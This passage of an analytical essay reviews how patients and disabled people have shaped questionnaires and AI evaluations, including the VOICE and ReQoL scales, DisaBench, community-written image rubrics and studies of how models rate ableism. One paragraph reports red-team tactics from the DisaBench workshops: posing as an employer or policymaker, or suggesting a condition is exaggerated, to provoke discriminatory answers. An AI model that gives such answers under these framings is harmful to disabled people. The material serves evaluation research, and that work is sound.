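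Fifteen people on two expert panels then reviewed the draft. One panel was volunteers from the focus groups, who checked that the questions matched what the groups had intended. The other was former inpatients who had not seen the material before. They changed some items and some of the language, but did not dispute the basic intentions. The researchers then gave the questionnaire to current inpatients in groups of ten. They watched each group fill it in, fixed whatever was ambiguous and tried again, until the fifth group had no trouble with it.

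Statistical testing came last and changed little. According to Evans and colleagues, the researchers started with 34 items, cut them to 22 by removing duplicates and less relevant questions, and dropped another duplicate after the trials on the wards. The reliability tests removed two more, leaving 19. When 40 inpatients completed the questionnaire twice, six to ten days apart, their scores matched closely (0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). Most of the people in these tests had a diagnosis of active psychosis, although according to a standard textbook, such testing works only with people who are "cognitively intact". Rose argues that the participants gave consistent answers because the questions made sense to them.

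The researchers also ran a factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers tend to rise and fall together. Based on answers from 137 people, the questions fell into two groups, which the researchers named "interaction" (contact with staff) and "security" (whether patients felt safe). No factor for the ward environment appeared, although most scales of this kind have one. Rose's explanation is that clinical researchers think the environment is important, whereas patients mentioned the building and the food but did not dwell on them.

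The result is less surprising than it looks. Patients had said little about the environment, so the researchers wrote no questions about it, and a factor analysis can only group questions that are on the form. The real evidence of what patients care about comes from the focus groups, where they talked at length about staff and safety. How long people talk about something is a reasonable but imperfect guide to how much they care about it, since a patient who is bothered by a dirty bathroom may not have much to say about it.

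Naming the factors also takes some judgement, as Rose acknowledges. In *Experience of Inpatient Mental Health Care*, Bakolis, Gupta and Wykes (2022) analysed VOICE answers from a larger group of 670 patients. They again found two factors, which they called "trust" and "involvement". The question about feeling safe on the ward fell under trust, so security, which Rose presents as a distinctive finding, did not reappear as a separate factor.

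VOICE has gaps too. Focus group participants raised discharge planning, but the researchers left it out because they meant to use the questionnaire soon after admission. *Measuring Experience of Inpatient Child and Adolescent Mental Health Services (CAMHS)* criticizes VOICE for omitting experiences of coercion and relationships between patients. The final items support the criticism about coercion, the issue that split the survivor movement. One item is about having a say in treatment, but none is about restraint, seclusion or forced medication, even though survivors helped to write the questionnaire and every focus group included people who had experienced coercive treatment. Rose thinks the recruitment was partly at fault, because clinicians chose whom to put forward and filtered out people they judged too vulnerable, who had probably been coerced most.

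### Adapting an old scale or changing what gets measured

The VOICE team created its measure from scratch. Many researchers prefer to keep an established scale so that they can compare their results with earlier ones, which limits what their partners can change. In the survey on violence and health, Nicolaidis and colleagues told the advisory boards to change a question only if it caused a significant problem, such as board members not understanding it. The boards could add definitions, clearer instructions and pictures for the answer options, and they could reword a question as long as the underlying idea stayed the same. They could not split or remove a question that counted towards a score.

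The boards had real choices within these limits. Each compared three depression scales, and both picked the same one. Board members, who included autistic people, blind people and people with intellectual disabilities, sometimes had opposing needs. Of the 350 people who took the survey, 75% said all or most of the questions were easy to understand. All but one of the adapted health scales also had good internal consistency, meaning that answers to questions on the same scale tended to correlate. These results suggest the adapted scales were usable, but we can't tell from them how much worse the originals would have done.

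Several members of that team also belong to AASPIRE, a partnership of autistic and non-autistic researchers and community members in the United States. A later paper, *Creating accessible survey instruments for use with autistic adults* (Nicolaidis, Raymaker and colleagues, 2020), warns against using scales made for other populations without careful testing. It also recommends going beyond rewording by adding questions where autistic people's experience of the subject differs.

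AASPIRE has since found a case where even that was not enough. *Self- and Caregiver-Reported Choice-Making in Autistic Adults* (Kim, Gillespie-Lynch and colleagues, 2026) describes a panel of people with academic, professional and lived experience that identified self-determination as a priority. The panel considered the existing scales inadequate because they did not capture whether autistic adults had meaningful opportunities to choose. Researchers had mostly treated self-determination as something inside the person, such as motivation or the ability to plan. A man whose parents make all his decisions might therefore score badly, and a reader could conclude that he lacked drive. UPIAS had made a similar complaint about the Disability Alliance's assessments of individuals.

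The team kept an adapted version of an old self-determination scale and wrote a new 13-item scale about opportunities to choose. It tested drafts in interviews with 17 autistic adults and six caregivers. Interviewees found it hard to answer questions that covered a broad area of life and gave several examples, so the team limited each question to a single decision, ranging from what to wear to where to live. The team also replaced the word "freedom", which could imply that more choice is always better, with wording about whether a person "gets to" make the decision.

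In arthritis research, patients changed the list of outcomes that trials record. OMERACT, an international network that agrees on what rheumatology trials should measure, invited patients to its 2002 conference. The patients brought up fatigue, which was not in the standard set of outcomes for rheumatoid arthritis, and OMERACT later recommended that trials measure it. Before that, researchers could truthfully report that a drug reduced pain and swelling without recording whether patients were still exhausted. For an AI evaluation, the equivalent would be a new category of harm that editing the existing rubric would not produce.

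### Settling disputes over wording

People who share decisions also have to resolve disagreements. *Public involvement in health outcomes research* (Grundy, Keetharuth and colleagues, 2019) gives the best account of how they do this. It describes the development of Recovering Quality of Life (ReQoL), a British questionnaire for people who use mental health services. Only seven of the 19 members of the main decision-making group were service users, but service users also met separately to work out what they wanted to say without clinicians in the room.

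The service users were deeply concerned about the word "recovery", which some of them associated with pressure to behave normally. The group agreed on a definition under which a person can have distressing symptoms and still have a good quality of life. Service users also asked whether patients had helped write the older questionnaires that the team had borrowed items from. The researchers decided they didn't have time to find out, and that the items could stay if service users tested them thoroughly.

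The service users reviewed the first pool of 122 items and suggested 58 more, nine of which covered topics they thought were missing. The team added an item about being consumed by anger, but dropped items about sex and the side effects of medication because these would not apply to everyone. That rule is sensible for a questionnaire meant for many conditions, but it disadvantages people whose main problem is one that others don't share.

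Service users disagreed about the item "I felt guilty". Those on the team considered it important, but others, whom the team interviewed as research participants, pointed out that guilt can be a good sign, because someone may have become well enough to appreciate what they did while they were ill. It can also be a sign of harsh self-criticism. A "yes" could therefore mean a better or a worse quality of life, and the group dropped the item because no scoring rule could separate the two. Dropping it somewhat reduced the measure's coverage, because the team had earlier turned down "I felt stupid" partly on the grounds that "I felt guilty" already covered the idea.

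Everyone who disagreed about that item had used mental health services, so the team could not settle it by deferring to lived experience. Views conflicted similarly on 20 items, which the interviewers listed before the meeting so that the group could spend longer on them. Items that people strongly disagreed about went on to the next round of testing if possible. Grundy and colleagues also advise teams to agree at the start on what makes a good questionnaire, so that they can refer to this later.

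Thousands of people then completed draft versions, and the researchers ranked the items on each theme by statistical performance. The group also wanted to preserve what the questions covered, so the final ten-item version includes "I felt hopeful about my future", even though it ranked last of the four items about hope. Clinicians thought six items would be enough, but service users wanted more, and the group chose ten because they performed better statistically and added little work.

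Reviewing the extra items added three weeks to the timetable, and service users needed paid days to prepare for meetings. Grundy and colleagues count the result as a success, but they acknowledge that they did not formally evaluate the effect of involvement, and that they recruited for expertise and did not try to ensure diversity.

### Does a questionnaire made by service users work better?

Few measures have involved patients fully enough to test what participation changes. *Including people with lived experience* (Jenkins, Bale and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 193 patient-reported measures, of which only 6.7% had involved patients at every stage. Molloy (2025), lead author of a more recent review of mental health measures, reports in *Co-development of patient reported-outcome measures* that the review found 23 that met its definition of co-development. Service users were least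 involved in statistical testing. Molloy adds that researchers and clinicians do not yet use these measures widely.

VOICE is the exception because researchers have used it alongside a conventional scale in a randomized trial. *Improving patient experiences of mental health inpatient care* (Wykes, Csipke and colleagues, 2017) studied 1,108 patients on 16 wards whose staff received training in therapeutic activities, such as groups for people who hear voices. The wards received the training at randomly chosen times, so those still waiting served as a comparison. Patients did not know whether their ward had received it. They completed VOICE, the main outcome, and the Service Satisfaction Scale: Residential Services Evaluation (SSS-Res), a 33-item questionnaire developed without patients.

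Bakolis and colleagues later reanalysed the trial with newer methods for this type of design. The table gives the estimated effect of the training in standard deviations, so that the scales can be compared. Negative numbers mean that patients viewed their care more favourably, and brackets show 95% confidence intervals. The original report gave the SSS-Res results in points, which are divided here by 27.1, the standard deviation before training.

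| Analysis and patients | VOICE | SSS-Res |
|---|---|---|
| Original, all patients | −0.18 (−0.38 to 0.01) | about −0.15 (−0.34 to 0.03) |
| Original, detained patients | −0.35 (−0.57 to −0.12) | about −0.31 (−0.53 to −0.09) |
| Reanalysis, all patients | −0.29 (−0.54 to −0.05) | −0.24 (−0.52 to 0.15) |
| Reanalysis, detained patients | −0.48 (−0.88 to −0.08) | −0.36 (−0.68 to −0.04), environment questions only |

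In the original analysis, both VOICE and SSS-Res showed a clear benefit for detained patients, almost none for voluntary patients, and no clear benefit for patients as a whole. In the reanalysis, VOICE showed a statistically significant benefit overall, but SSS-Res did not. Bakolis and colleagues concluded that VOICE captured patients' perceptions better.

Their evidence for this is weak. The two overall estimates, 0.29 and 0.24, are close, and their confidence intervals overlap almost completely. Only one interval crosses zero, but that doesn't show that the scales differ. The researchers would need to have tested the difference directly, and they report no such test, although patients had filled in both questionnaires. Within VOICE, only the trust questions detected a change, not the involvement questions. Total scores on VOICE and SSS-Res also correlated at 0.82 when Evans and colleagues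 first compared them, so patients who were unhappy on one scale were usually unhappy on the other.

Treating sensitivity as a virtue is also a problem here because the ward records in the original trial don't establish that the training improved care. The average number of activities on a ward rose from 6.3 to 7.8, with a confidence interval that included no change. Bakolis and colleagues assumed that care had improved and that a good scale should therefore detect an improvement. If care stayed much the same for some patients, a scale that showed no effect for them was right.

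SSS-Res also differs from VOICE in origin and content, not just authorship. It comes from a general satisfaction scale for services, and its items on ease of parking and on programme activities such as Alcoholics Anonymous are of little use to someone detained on a London ward. Clinicians writing a new questionnaire for those wards might have left such items out even without patients' help. Wykes also helped develop VOICE and is an author of both analyses of the trial.

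VOICE did about as well as SSS-Res, a longer conventional questionnaire, and has items on respect for patients' religion and ethnic background that SSS-Res lacks. A hospital that wants to know about those things has a good reason to prefer VOICE. But the trial cannot show that service users' involvement made the scores more accurate.

### Recruitment is easier to study than validity

Much stronger comparative evidence exists on whether involving patients or the public has a different benefit, helping clinical trials recruit. *Impact of patient and public involvement on enrolment and retention* (Crocker, Ricci-Cabello and colleagues, 2018) combined studies of this effect. Across seven randomized studies, involvement raised the odds of enrolling by 16% (odds ratio 1.16, 95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.34). If 100 of every 1,000 patients would ordinarily join a trial, about 14 more would join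 with involvement, though the true figure could be from one to 30.

Crocker and colleagues also estimated the effect separately for projects that involved someone with lived experience of the condition, as a patient or a carer. The odds ratio was 3.14 for these projects and 1.07 for the rest. The reviewers urge caution about this result, which comes from an exploratory analysis that added 12 non-randomized studies to the seven randomized ones. They rated every non-randomized study at serious or critical risk of bias. Projects that involve people with lived experience may also differ from other projects in many ways that affect recruitment.

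The individual results also varied widely. In one American diabetes study, Catholic churches designed and ran the recruitment, and the odds of enrolment were about 13 times higher than with the researchers' own methods. In another, churches recruited African Americans with diabetes, and enrolment was lower than through the health system. The researchers suggested that people might not want their congregation to know about their illness. Both studies were non-randomized, so the figures are uncertain, but the explanation shows why a trusted community organization may not suit every purpose.

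Nearly all the involvement in the randomized studies concerned information for patients, such as leaflets. Crocker and colleagues found no study that tested whether involving people in choosing a trial's question or designing the trial affected recruitment. Even a large effect on recruitment would not show that a trial measured the right thing, because a well-written leaflet can bring more people into a study whose outcome scale omits a symptom that matters to patients, such as fatigue.

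### Telling a better measure from a different one

Involvement clearly changes questionnaires. It is harder to say when a change is an improvement, partly because the people who make these measures often treat involvement itself as proof of improvement. Rose says the way SURE's team generated its measures gives them face validity, meaning they look relevant to the people who use them. This is partly right for a questionnaire about patients' perceptions, since patients are the best judges of whether it covers what they care about. But if involvement guarantees validity by definition, no result could show that it had failed to help.

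A more demanding approach is to predict how scores should behave and then check. The glossary that Bakolis and colleagues published with their paper defines construct validity as a match between hypotheses made in advance and the relationships found in the data. Evans and colleagues made two such predictions for VOICE. They expected detained patients to view their wards more negatively, and they did. They also expected more negative views among patients from minority ethnic communities, because earlier interview studies had found them, but neither VOICE nor SSS-Res showed any difference. Perhaps these wards served such patients better than most wards do, or perhaps people held back because they were still in hospital when they answered. SURE's researchers had suspected similar reticence in surveys of satisfaction with ECT.

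AASPIRE's new scale did better on this kind of test. Data from 839 autistic adults confirmed the team's predictions that people with more opportunities to choose would tend to live more independently and need less support. Scores on the new scale were also related to scores on the older self-determination scale, but were less strongly associated with quality of life than the older scale's scores, as the team had expected. This is decent evidence that the panel had identified something distinct. It doesn't show that researchers working alone would have missed it, because there was no such group for comparison.

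Sometimes partners contribute a claim that researchers can test. Jenkins and colleagues were writing a questionnaire for people with psychosis about feeling less than human. Psychologists distinguish between seeing oneself as less than human and feeling that other people do. The project's consultants, who had experienced psychosis, thought the two were inseparable, and the team wrote six items about being made to feel this way by particular groups of people. If the psychologists are right, a score that includes those items mixes two things, whereas if the consultants are right, earlier questionnaires divided a single experience. Researchers could check whether answers to the two kinds of question correlate, though two separate experiences might also correlate because one causes the other.

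Having service users ask the questions is different from having them write the questions. Evans and colleagues cite several earlier comparisons of service-user researchers with conventional ones, including a randomized study of whether interviewers' disclosure of their own mental illness affected the discrimination that service users reported. These comparisons found some differences in how the researchers analysed interviews, but none in the quantitative results. If that holds generally, hiring service users to administer an unchanged questionnaire is unlikely to change the numbers much, and any large effect would have to come from changing the questions.

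A fair test of whether sharing decisions with affected people produces a better measure would need two teams writing measures of the same thing, with the same time and money, and affected people sharing the decisions in only one of them. The same respondents would complete both measures so that the two could be compared directly. Researchers would have to repeat this with several pairs of teams, because one team might be better at writing questionnaires. They would also need an outcome that neither team controlled. Compulsory readmission is an obvious choice for psychiatric wards, since Wykes and colleagues note that people with negative views of their inpatient care are more likely to return under compulsion. The better questionnaire should predict those readmissions more accurately. None of the comparisons described here comes close to this design.

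An AI evaluation team could run the same test with two rubrics, at least for some harms. For cooking advice to blind users, it could have people follow the instructions in a supervised kitchen with a safely heated dummy pan, then check which rubric better identifies the instructions that lead to burns. Text that demeans a group has no such physical result, so the closest substitute would be to check which rubric better predicts the judgements of group members who didn't help write either one. That works only to the extent that those members agree with each other.

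## What have disabled people and other communities changed when they wrote the criteria?

A few research teams have let disabled people and other communities write criteria for AI models, though none has run a test as strict as that. Their work shows which criteria people ask for and how hard those criteria are to apply. For chatbots, the fullest example is DisaBench, the Microsoft test that includes the egg question.

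### Twelve kinds of harm

Kim and colleagues chose not to start from an existing list of harms. Disabled people and red-teaming staff, whose job is to provoke models into harmful behaviour, first tried out several AI models together. More than 100 disabled people attended five one-hour online workshops and described what went wrong when they used such systems. The team also drew on focus groups from 2023, in which Gadiraju and colleagues had identified subtle stereotypes about disability in language models. Five working sessions then produced twelve categories, in five groups, from this material.

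| Group | What it covers | Prompts in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice | Physically dangerous instructions; advice that costs someone a job, money or an accommodation; encouragement to hide a disability | 49 |
| Representational harms | Dehumanizing language; stereotypes; ignoring a disability that matters; worse answers once a user mentions a disability; pity or glorification | 81 |
| Behaviour reinforcement | Feeding harmful patterns linked to neurodivergence or mental illness | 22 |
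| Denial of human rights | Arguing for excluding disabled people from rights or services | 11 |
| Digital strain | Output so long or inconsistent that it overloads people who process information differently | 12 |

A general safety checklist would probably miss some of these harms. A very long answer can be accurate and polite, and a rater might even reward it for being thorough, but it may exhaust a reader with dyslexia. In one prompt, a user who feels unsafe leaving the house asks for a list of everything that could go wrong. A complete list would meet the request but also feed the fear. Kim and colleagues point out that knowing a chatbot is unreliable protects people from some bad answers but not from these, because the harm happens as they read.

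Workshop participants also told the team how to provoke harmful answers. One way was to write as an employer or policymaker, since a model may give them discriminatory reasoning that it would not give a disabled user. Another was to suggest that a contested condition, such as chronic fatigue, is exaggerated, and see whether the model agrees.

A category was kept only if the disabled contributors found it meaningful and the testers could observe it in model outputs. Contributors could therefore veto a category, but they could not insist on one that the testers had failed to reproduce. Kim and colleagues don't give an example of a vetoed category, and they kept no record of individual contributions, so nobody can check which of the twelve categories the workshops added. They recruited the workshop participants through a disability employee network, which leaves out disabled people without a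 job. This gap is notable because one of the test's categories covers advice that makes people lose work or money.

### What the test found

The team wrote 94 adversarial prompts and 81 benign ones, which were questions a disabled person might ask on an ordinary day. Three models answered all 175 prompts, giving 525 responses. Four annotators with lived experience of disability labelled the responses, with two assigned to each, and didn't know which model had written them. Where both annotators agreed, they labelled 17.5% of responses harmful. After a fifth person settled the disagreements, the figure was 23.6%.

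By the second count, 32.0% of responses from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick were harmful, compared with 22.9% from xAI's Grok-3 and 16.0% from Microsoft's own Phi-4. The ranking is the same without the disputed responses. All three models are now old, so these rates are a poor guide to current chatbots.

Harmful responses to benign prompts are more worrying than those to adversarial ones, because nobody was trying to get a bad answer. Of the benign prompts, 13.9% drew harmful responses. The rate was 30.3% for questions about work and money. But each category has only 10 to 32 prompts, and fewer once they are split into benign and adversarial, so a couple of responses can change a category's rate a lot.

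The annotators also rated how harmful each prompt was in itself, but these ratings explained only about 1% of the variation in whether models gave harmful responses. Prompts with the maximum rating of 5 drew harmful responses 17% of the time, compared with 51% for those rated 3.8. Models have presumably learned to be careful with the most shocking requests. A red team that chose prompts by how offensive they sounded would miss many of the failures in DisaBench.

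Kim and colleagues then ran two automated classifiers on the same responses. Of the responses the annotators had labelled harmful, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 1% and a hate-speech classifier flagged 2%, all in the stereotyping category. These tools look for things like hatred and threats, which makes the low rates less surprising, but a company still can't rely on them to find this kind of harm. The result doesn't rule out other kinds of automation, since the team didn't try giving a capable language model the twelve definitions and asking it to apply them.

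### Who decided the disputed cases

The annotators often disagreed. Kappa for the label "harmful" averaged 0.31 and ranged from 0.10 to 0.72 between pairs of annotators. By category, agreement was lowest for pity (0.09) and erasure (0.18), and highest for physical harm and stereotyping. Kim and colleagues interpret the low figures as a sign that disabled people really disagree about what counts as pity or erasure. All three authors were annotators, so misunderstanding the categories probably doesn't explain the low agreement.

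The kappa paradox may still explain some of the low agreement. Annotators disagreed most often about denial of human rights and advice about identity, splitting on 33% of responses, but neither category had the lowest kappa. The pity category had only 33 responses and the erasure category only 30. If annotators rarely flagged any of those responses, kappa could be low partly for that reason. The four underlying counts for each category would show whether this happened, but Kim and colleagues don't report them.

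The original pairs of raters disagreed on 143 responses (27.2%) and agreed that about 67 others were harmful. Although the project's premise is that lived experience is needed to recognize these harms, the fifth rater, who settled the disputes, had red-teaming expertise but no lived experience of disability. This rater labelled 57 of the disputed responses harmful and 86 safe, and so decided nearly half of the 124 or so responses counted as harmful in the 23.6% figure. A different rule for settling disputes could have produced a very different score.

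Kim and colleagues use the fifth rater as evidence for that premise, reporting that this person flagged fewer subtle harms than annotators whose own experience matched the category. But they give no figures for the comparison, and it concerns a single person. On the disputed responses, the annotators had by definition said "harmful" half the time, and the fifth rater did so 40% of the time, which isn't a large difference. The annotators also had professional expertise in areas such as accessibility, which could explain some of the gap.

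The annotators had experience of mobility impairments, neurodivergence, mental health conditions and low vision, but none of the authors was Deaf or hard of hearing. The test's 30.0% harm rate for prompts about hearing and speech therefore depends largely on the judgement of people with other disabilities. Each annotator also tended to give the highest harm ratings to the categories closest to their own experience, so a Deaf annotator might well have changed that figure.

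### Criteria for pictures

Johnson and colleagues asked communities what makes a good picture of objects that matter to them. They held hour-long workshops with 10 blind or low-vision people in the UK, nine people from Tamil Nadu in India and eight from neighbouring Kerala. Participants looked at AI-generated images and real photographs, or listened to descriptions of them, and judged whether each was fit to show the public. They then listed what a proper depiction needs. The researchers, some of whom belonged to these communities, turned the answers into short rubrics of yes/no criteria, and an image had to meet every criterion to pass.

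The rubric for a guide cane, which blind people hold diagonally across the body to detect obstacles, has seven criteria. Anyone might have written some of them, such as the requirements that the cane be long and have white sections. Others exclude lookalikes, including wooden walking sticks. Participants explained that walking sticks belong mostly to sighted people, so a picture that shows one instead of a guide cane leaves out something distinctive about blind people's lives. People from Kerala wanted pictures of the *Chundan Vallam*, a long racing boat, to include the standing oarsman who directs the crew. Participants from all three communities cared about whether the object would work and whether a viewer could mistake it for something else.

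The rubrics that GPT-4o wrote for comparison contained errors. The one for a braille notetaker required a visual display, and the one for the *mridangam*, a South Indian drum, left out the black circle on the drumhead that gives the instrument its tone. GPT-4o did much better on the Kerala saree, so someone could argue that participation is needed only until models know more about these subjects.

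Notetakers come with either a QWERTY or a braille keyboard, so a picture of either is accurate. Blind participants consistently preferred the braille keyboard because it emphasizes a culture of touch and fits their campaign for public investment in accessible technology. Even a model with complete information about notetakers couldn't predict from those facts alone which accurate picture blind people want the public to see.

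Participants disagreed with one another on 33% of the workshop images. Johnson and colleagues left out any criterion that participants strongly disputed, such as whether a guide cane may have red reflective tape on it. This makes the rubric easier to defend but not neutral, because a cane with red tape can now pass even though some participants objected to it and the dispute was never settled. They acknowledge that dropping contested criteria may reproduce the dominant view within a community.

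When a researcher applied the finished rubrics to the workshop images, the results matched the participants' majority judgement for over 80% of the images. This is a weak test because those same judgements had shaped the rubrics. A test with new images and new participants would have been better.

### Can a model apply the community's rules?

The team also tested whether a model could take over the judging once the community had finished its part. GPT-4o and the researcher who had led the work on each object both applied the rubrics to 50 new images of that object. Their verdicts agreed for 78% to 88% of images. However, the researchers failed most of the images, so a judge that failed every image would also have agreed with them most of the time. The last two columns below are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

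| Object | Researcher passed | GPT-4o passed | Agreement | Agreement if the judge failed everything | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% | 60% | 0.7 |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 21% | 88% | 88% | 0.6 |
| Mridangam (drum) | 10% | 21% | 84% | 90% | 0.4 |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% | 92% | 0.3 |
| Pallanguzhi (board game) | 18% | 12% | 78% | 82% | 0.1 |
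| Chundan Vallam (boat) | 0% | 17% | 83% | 100% | 0 |

The guide cane is the only object for which GPT-4o did clearly better than automatically rejecting every image. For the notetaker, it passed 20% of the images when only 8% should have passed. Johnson and colleagues also checked the 48 criteria one by one. GPT-4o was right 98% of the time about whether a cane was white, but it agreed with the researcher only 39% of the time about whether the braille was valid. Sighted viewers are unlikely to notice nonsense braille, so this is one of the errors that a community-written rubric is most useful for catching. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may well be better at judging shapes. A team would need to check each criterion separately, because a single agreement figure can hide such failures.

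### Do models already judge ableism as disabled people do?

A company could skip the workshops if models' judgements already matched those of disabled people. Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2025) compared the two sets of judgements in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*. They collected 200 social media comments, largely by searching for posts in which disabled people had called out ableism, and classed 175 as ableist. Four language models and 130 disabled people in the United States rated the comments from 1 to 10 for ableism and, separately, for toxicity, meaning rudeness likely to drive someone out of a discussion.

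In *Disability Across Cultures*, Phutane and Vashistha (2025) later used Llama 3.1 again, along with newer versions of the other three models, to rate 100 of these comments. They also added disabled raters in India. The table gives the average ratings for the ableist comments. The second study's scale started at 0 rather than 1.

| Rater | Ableism, first study | Toxicity, first study | Ableism, second study | Toxicity, second study |
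|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people, US | 7.15 | 7.07 | 6.47 | 6.55 |
| Disabled people, India | – | – | 6.97 | 7.13 |
| Non-disabled people, US | 6.19 | 6.01 | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 7.73 | 6.28 | 8.98 | 7.57 |
| Claude | 8.23 | 6.50 | 8.32 | 7.19 |
| Gemini | 5.49 | 5.32 | 9.32 | 8.34 |
| Llama | 7.34 | 6.91 | 7.61 | 7.06 |

Kim and colleagues cite the first study as having found that AI systems systematically underestimate harm to disabled people. Its results support this for toxicity but not for ableism. Three conventional toxicity classifiers averaged between 3.3 and 4.0, where disabled people averaged 7.07, and GPT-4, Claude and Gemini also underestimated toxicity. Only Gemini rated the comments significantly less ableist than disabled people did. Claude rated them significantly more ableist, and GPT-4 and Llama rated them slightly more ableist, by amounts that could be chance.

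Disabled people who thought a comment was ableist generally thought it was toxic too. The models tended to recognize that a comment was ableist but still rate it as less toxic. A moderation system that removes comments according to their toxicity could therefore leave a comment up even when the model correctly identified the ableism.

Models can also overrate ableism. One of the 25 non-ableist comments explained that a certain word is a slur that hurts people with dwarfism. Disabled raters gave the comment 1.33 for ableism, while Claude gave it 6.6 and Llama 6.0. A filter built on the models' ratings might delete this objection to the slur.

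By the second study, Gemini had gone from the lowest ableism rating to the highest, and all four models rated ableism higher than both groups of disabled people did. The studies used different scales, comments and prompts, so we can't attribute the whole change to the new model versions. But the American raters' average fell slightly while Gemini's rose by almost four points, which is more than the difference in scales can explain. The claim that models underestimate ableism was too simple in the first study and wrong for these four models in the second. Since a newer version reversed Gemini's result, neither study is much of a guide to the models of late 2026.

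Average ratings also hide disagreement about particular comments. In the first study, Llama's average toxicity rating was close to that of disabled people, but the correlation between their ratings of individual ableist comments was only 0.48. *Beyond Keywords* (Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on ableism towards autistic people and found a likely cause. The models tended to rely on keywords, whereas human annotators considered the speaker and the context.

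The Indian ratings make it harder to treat any one rating as correct. Disabled Americans gave "It's amazing how positive you are!" an average of 5.28 for ableism, while disabled Indians, many of whom took such remarks as encouragement, gave it 1.63. The Americans gave a comment asking whether someone's partner really loves them 0.67, since it could be said to anyone, while the Indians gave it 8.13. These averages are rough, because only 45 people took part in India and each comment had three to five raters. Using models developed in India did not solve the problem. Most of the four tested rated ableism at or below the level that disabled Indians did, and they sometimes got the meaning of comments entirely wrong.

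Disabled people don't always prefer what other disabled people write. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026), 110 disabled people marked ableist phrases in short stories, explained the problem and suggested corrections, and GPT-4o did the same. About a hundred other disabled people then compared the two sets, believing that an AI had produced both. They agreed with each set equally often, but 43.9% preferred GPT-4o's overall and 23.4% preferred the human one.

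This result counts against assuming that people will always prefer a community's own wording, but the comparison was uneven. GPT-4o had condensed many people's comments into the "human" set, which the researchers then edited, and participants liked the AI's set partly for its consistency. The human set did slightly better at identifying ableist phrases in six of the seven stories, and GPT-4o did better at correcting them in six of seven. These differences were too small to be reliable. If they are real, they suggest that disabled people should decide what goes into a rubric and that a model could help phrase it.

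### Thousands of communities

People who accept all this can still object that the approach won't scale. Johnson and colleagues needed 27 participants and several months of workshops for six objects. They say that a company whose model serves thousands of communities could not repeat their method for each one. DisaBench took ten sessions and covers three models in one language.

The usual answer, which Nguyen and colleagues gave for their New York workshops, is to involve people in the definition and then automate the rest. This works only if a machine can apply the definition faithfully. *ABLEIST* (Phutane, Jung and colleagues, 2025) offers the most encouraging evidence that one can. It sets out eight criteria for ableism in conversations about job candidates, such as treating an applicant as an inspiration or as a way to meet a diversity target. Four experts with lived experience of disability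 reviewed the criteria and helped refine them. GPT-5 then applied them to 100 conversations and scored between 0.75 and 0.97, depending on the criterion, on a measure where 1 is perfect and both missed harms and false alarms lower the score. Four standard moderation tools flagged none of the conversations.

However, the researchers had produced the labels that GPT-5 was scored against, and they needed three rounds of practice before they agreed well with each other. The high scores therefore show that GPT-5 can reproduce the researchers' reading of the criteria, but other disabled people might read them differently. The criteria flagged at least one harm in 99.7% of conversations about a disabled candidate, and one flagged example is a remark that disabled people can be as productive as anyone else with the right tools. Some disabled applicants would probably be glad to hear an employer say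 that.

A written definition doesn't guarantee even this much consistency. In *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context*, Gupta and Buryi (2026) had two language models apply a rubric with six kinds of harm to 576 responses from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The judges agreed well enough for their ratings to be usable on two of the six. One was encouraging people to mask, or hide, their neurodivergence, a harm that disabled contributors also put into DisaBench. On the other four (infantilizing language, stereotyping, refusals and treating neurodivergence as an illness), agreement was at or below chance. Some of these harms may have been rare in the responses, which makes agreement hard to measure.

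The proposal to concentrate on definitions also confuses two kinds of scale. A definition that a machine can apply lets a team test millions of responses instead of hundreds, but it doesn't reduce the number of communities that need a definition. Kim and colleagues think that a version of DisaBench in another language would need new work with disabled people who speak it, not just a translation. For instance, the English word "handicapped" is offensive, but its French equivalent is a normal official term. The gap between American and Indian ratings suggests that one definition may not be enough even for one language.

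To save effort, Johnson and colleagues suggest having a model draft a rubric, asking a few community members to review it, and holding full workshops only if they find serious faults. Under this rule, the saree rubric would have passed and the notetaker rubric would have gone to a workshop. The approach is a sensible way to catch factual errors, but it is less likely to reveal preferences. A blind reviewer might approve an accurate notetaker rubric that accepts either keyboard, and never be asked which one the public ought to see. Arnstein suspected a similar problem in the surveys about play areas. The team would at least need to ask reviewers explicitly what is missing.

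Another approach uses no rubrics. *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation* (Thieme, Marques and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which Microsoft researchers hired three disability organizations, two in Kenya and one in the United States. Over three months, each organization put together a library of photographs showing how its members want to be seen. This changed the aim from avoiding harm to showing something good. The Kenyan organization for people with vision impairments wanted pictures of blind students in school and blind people at work, because many Kenyans assume there is little point in educating a blind child.

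*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes the next step, in which one designated person from each organization rated AI-generated images from 1 to 5 and the researchers trained a separate model on each person's ratings. The trained models matched those ratings significantly better than standard image metrics or untrained language models did. About 300 ratings were enough to train a reliable model, but the model for the one community that supplied fewer was unreliable.

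This saves researchers the slow work of translating what people say into criteria that a machine can use, which is the hardest part of Johnson and colleagues' method to expand. But a scorer gives a number without a rule that other members of the community could read and dispute, and it learns one person's taste, however widely that person consulted beforehand. The researchers also removed the most offensive images, such as those with deformed bodies, to spare the raters, so they don't claim that the scorers can detect extreme harms. Each new community still needs 400 photographs, 300 ratings and an organization with time to spare.

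*AI From the Margins (AIM)* (2026) argues that even the definition stage is too late to start involving people, because somebody else has usually chosen the problem and the measure of success by then. It describes eight sessions in the Netherlands with 13 women and non-binary people of colour and five municipal policy workers. The sessions started from participants' own stories about healthcare, and participants decided whether AI should be involved at all. The paper presents the sessions as an illustration of its approach, not a test of whether it works. By AIM's standard, the disabled people who worked on DisaBench joined late. They could define harm in a chatbot's answers, but Microsoft had already decided to examine chatbot answers. Starting earlier would take more time with each community, so a company with a fixed budget would have to work with fewer communities.

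## Who decides what is harmful in mental-health tests of chatbots?

Disabled people helped write the categories for DisaBench, but clinicians have written most of the criteria in the large tests of how chatbots respond to people in mental distress. Psychiatrists, psychologists and crisis counsellors have a clear claim to this job because they train to recognize suicide risk, and a bad answer could lead to a death. People who have been suicidal or psychotic also have a claim, because they know what it is like to receive a bad answer.

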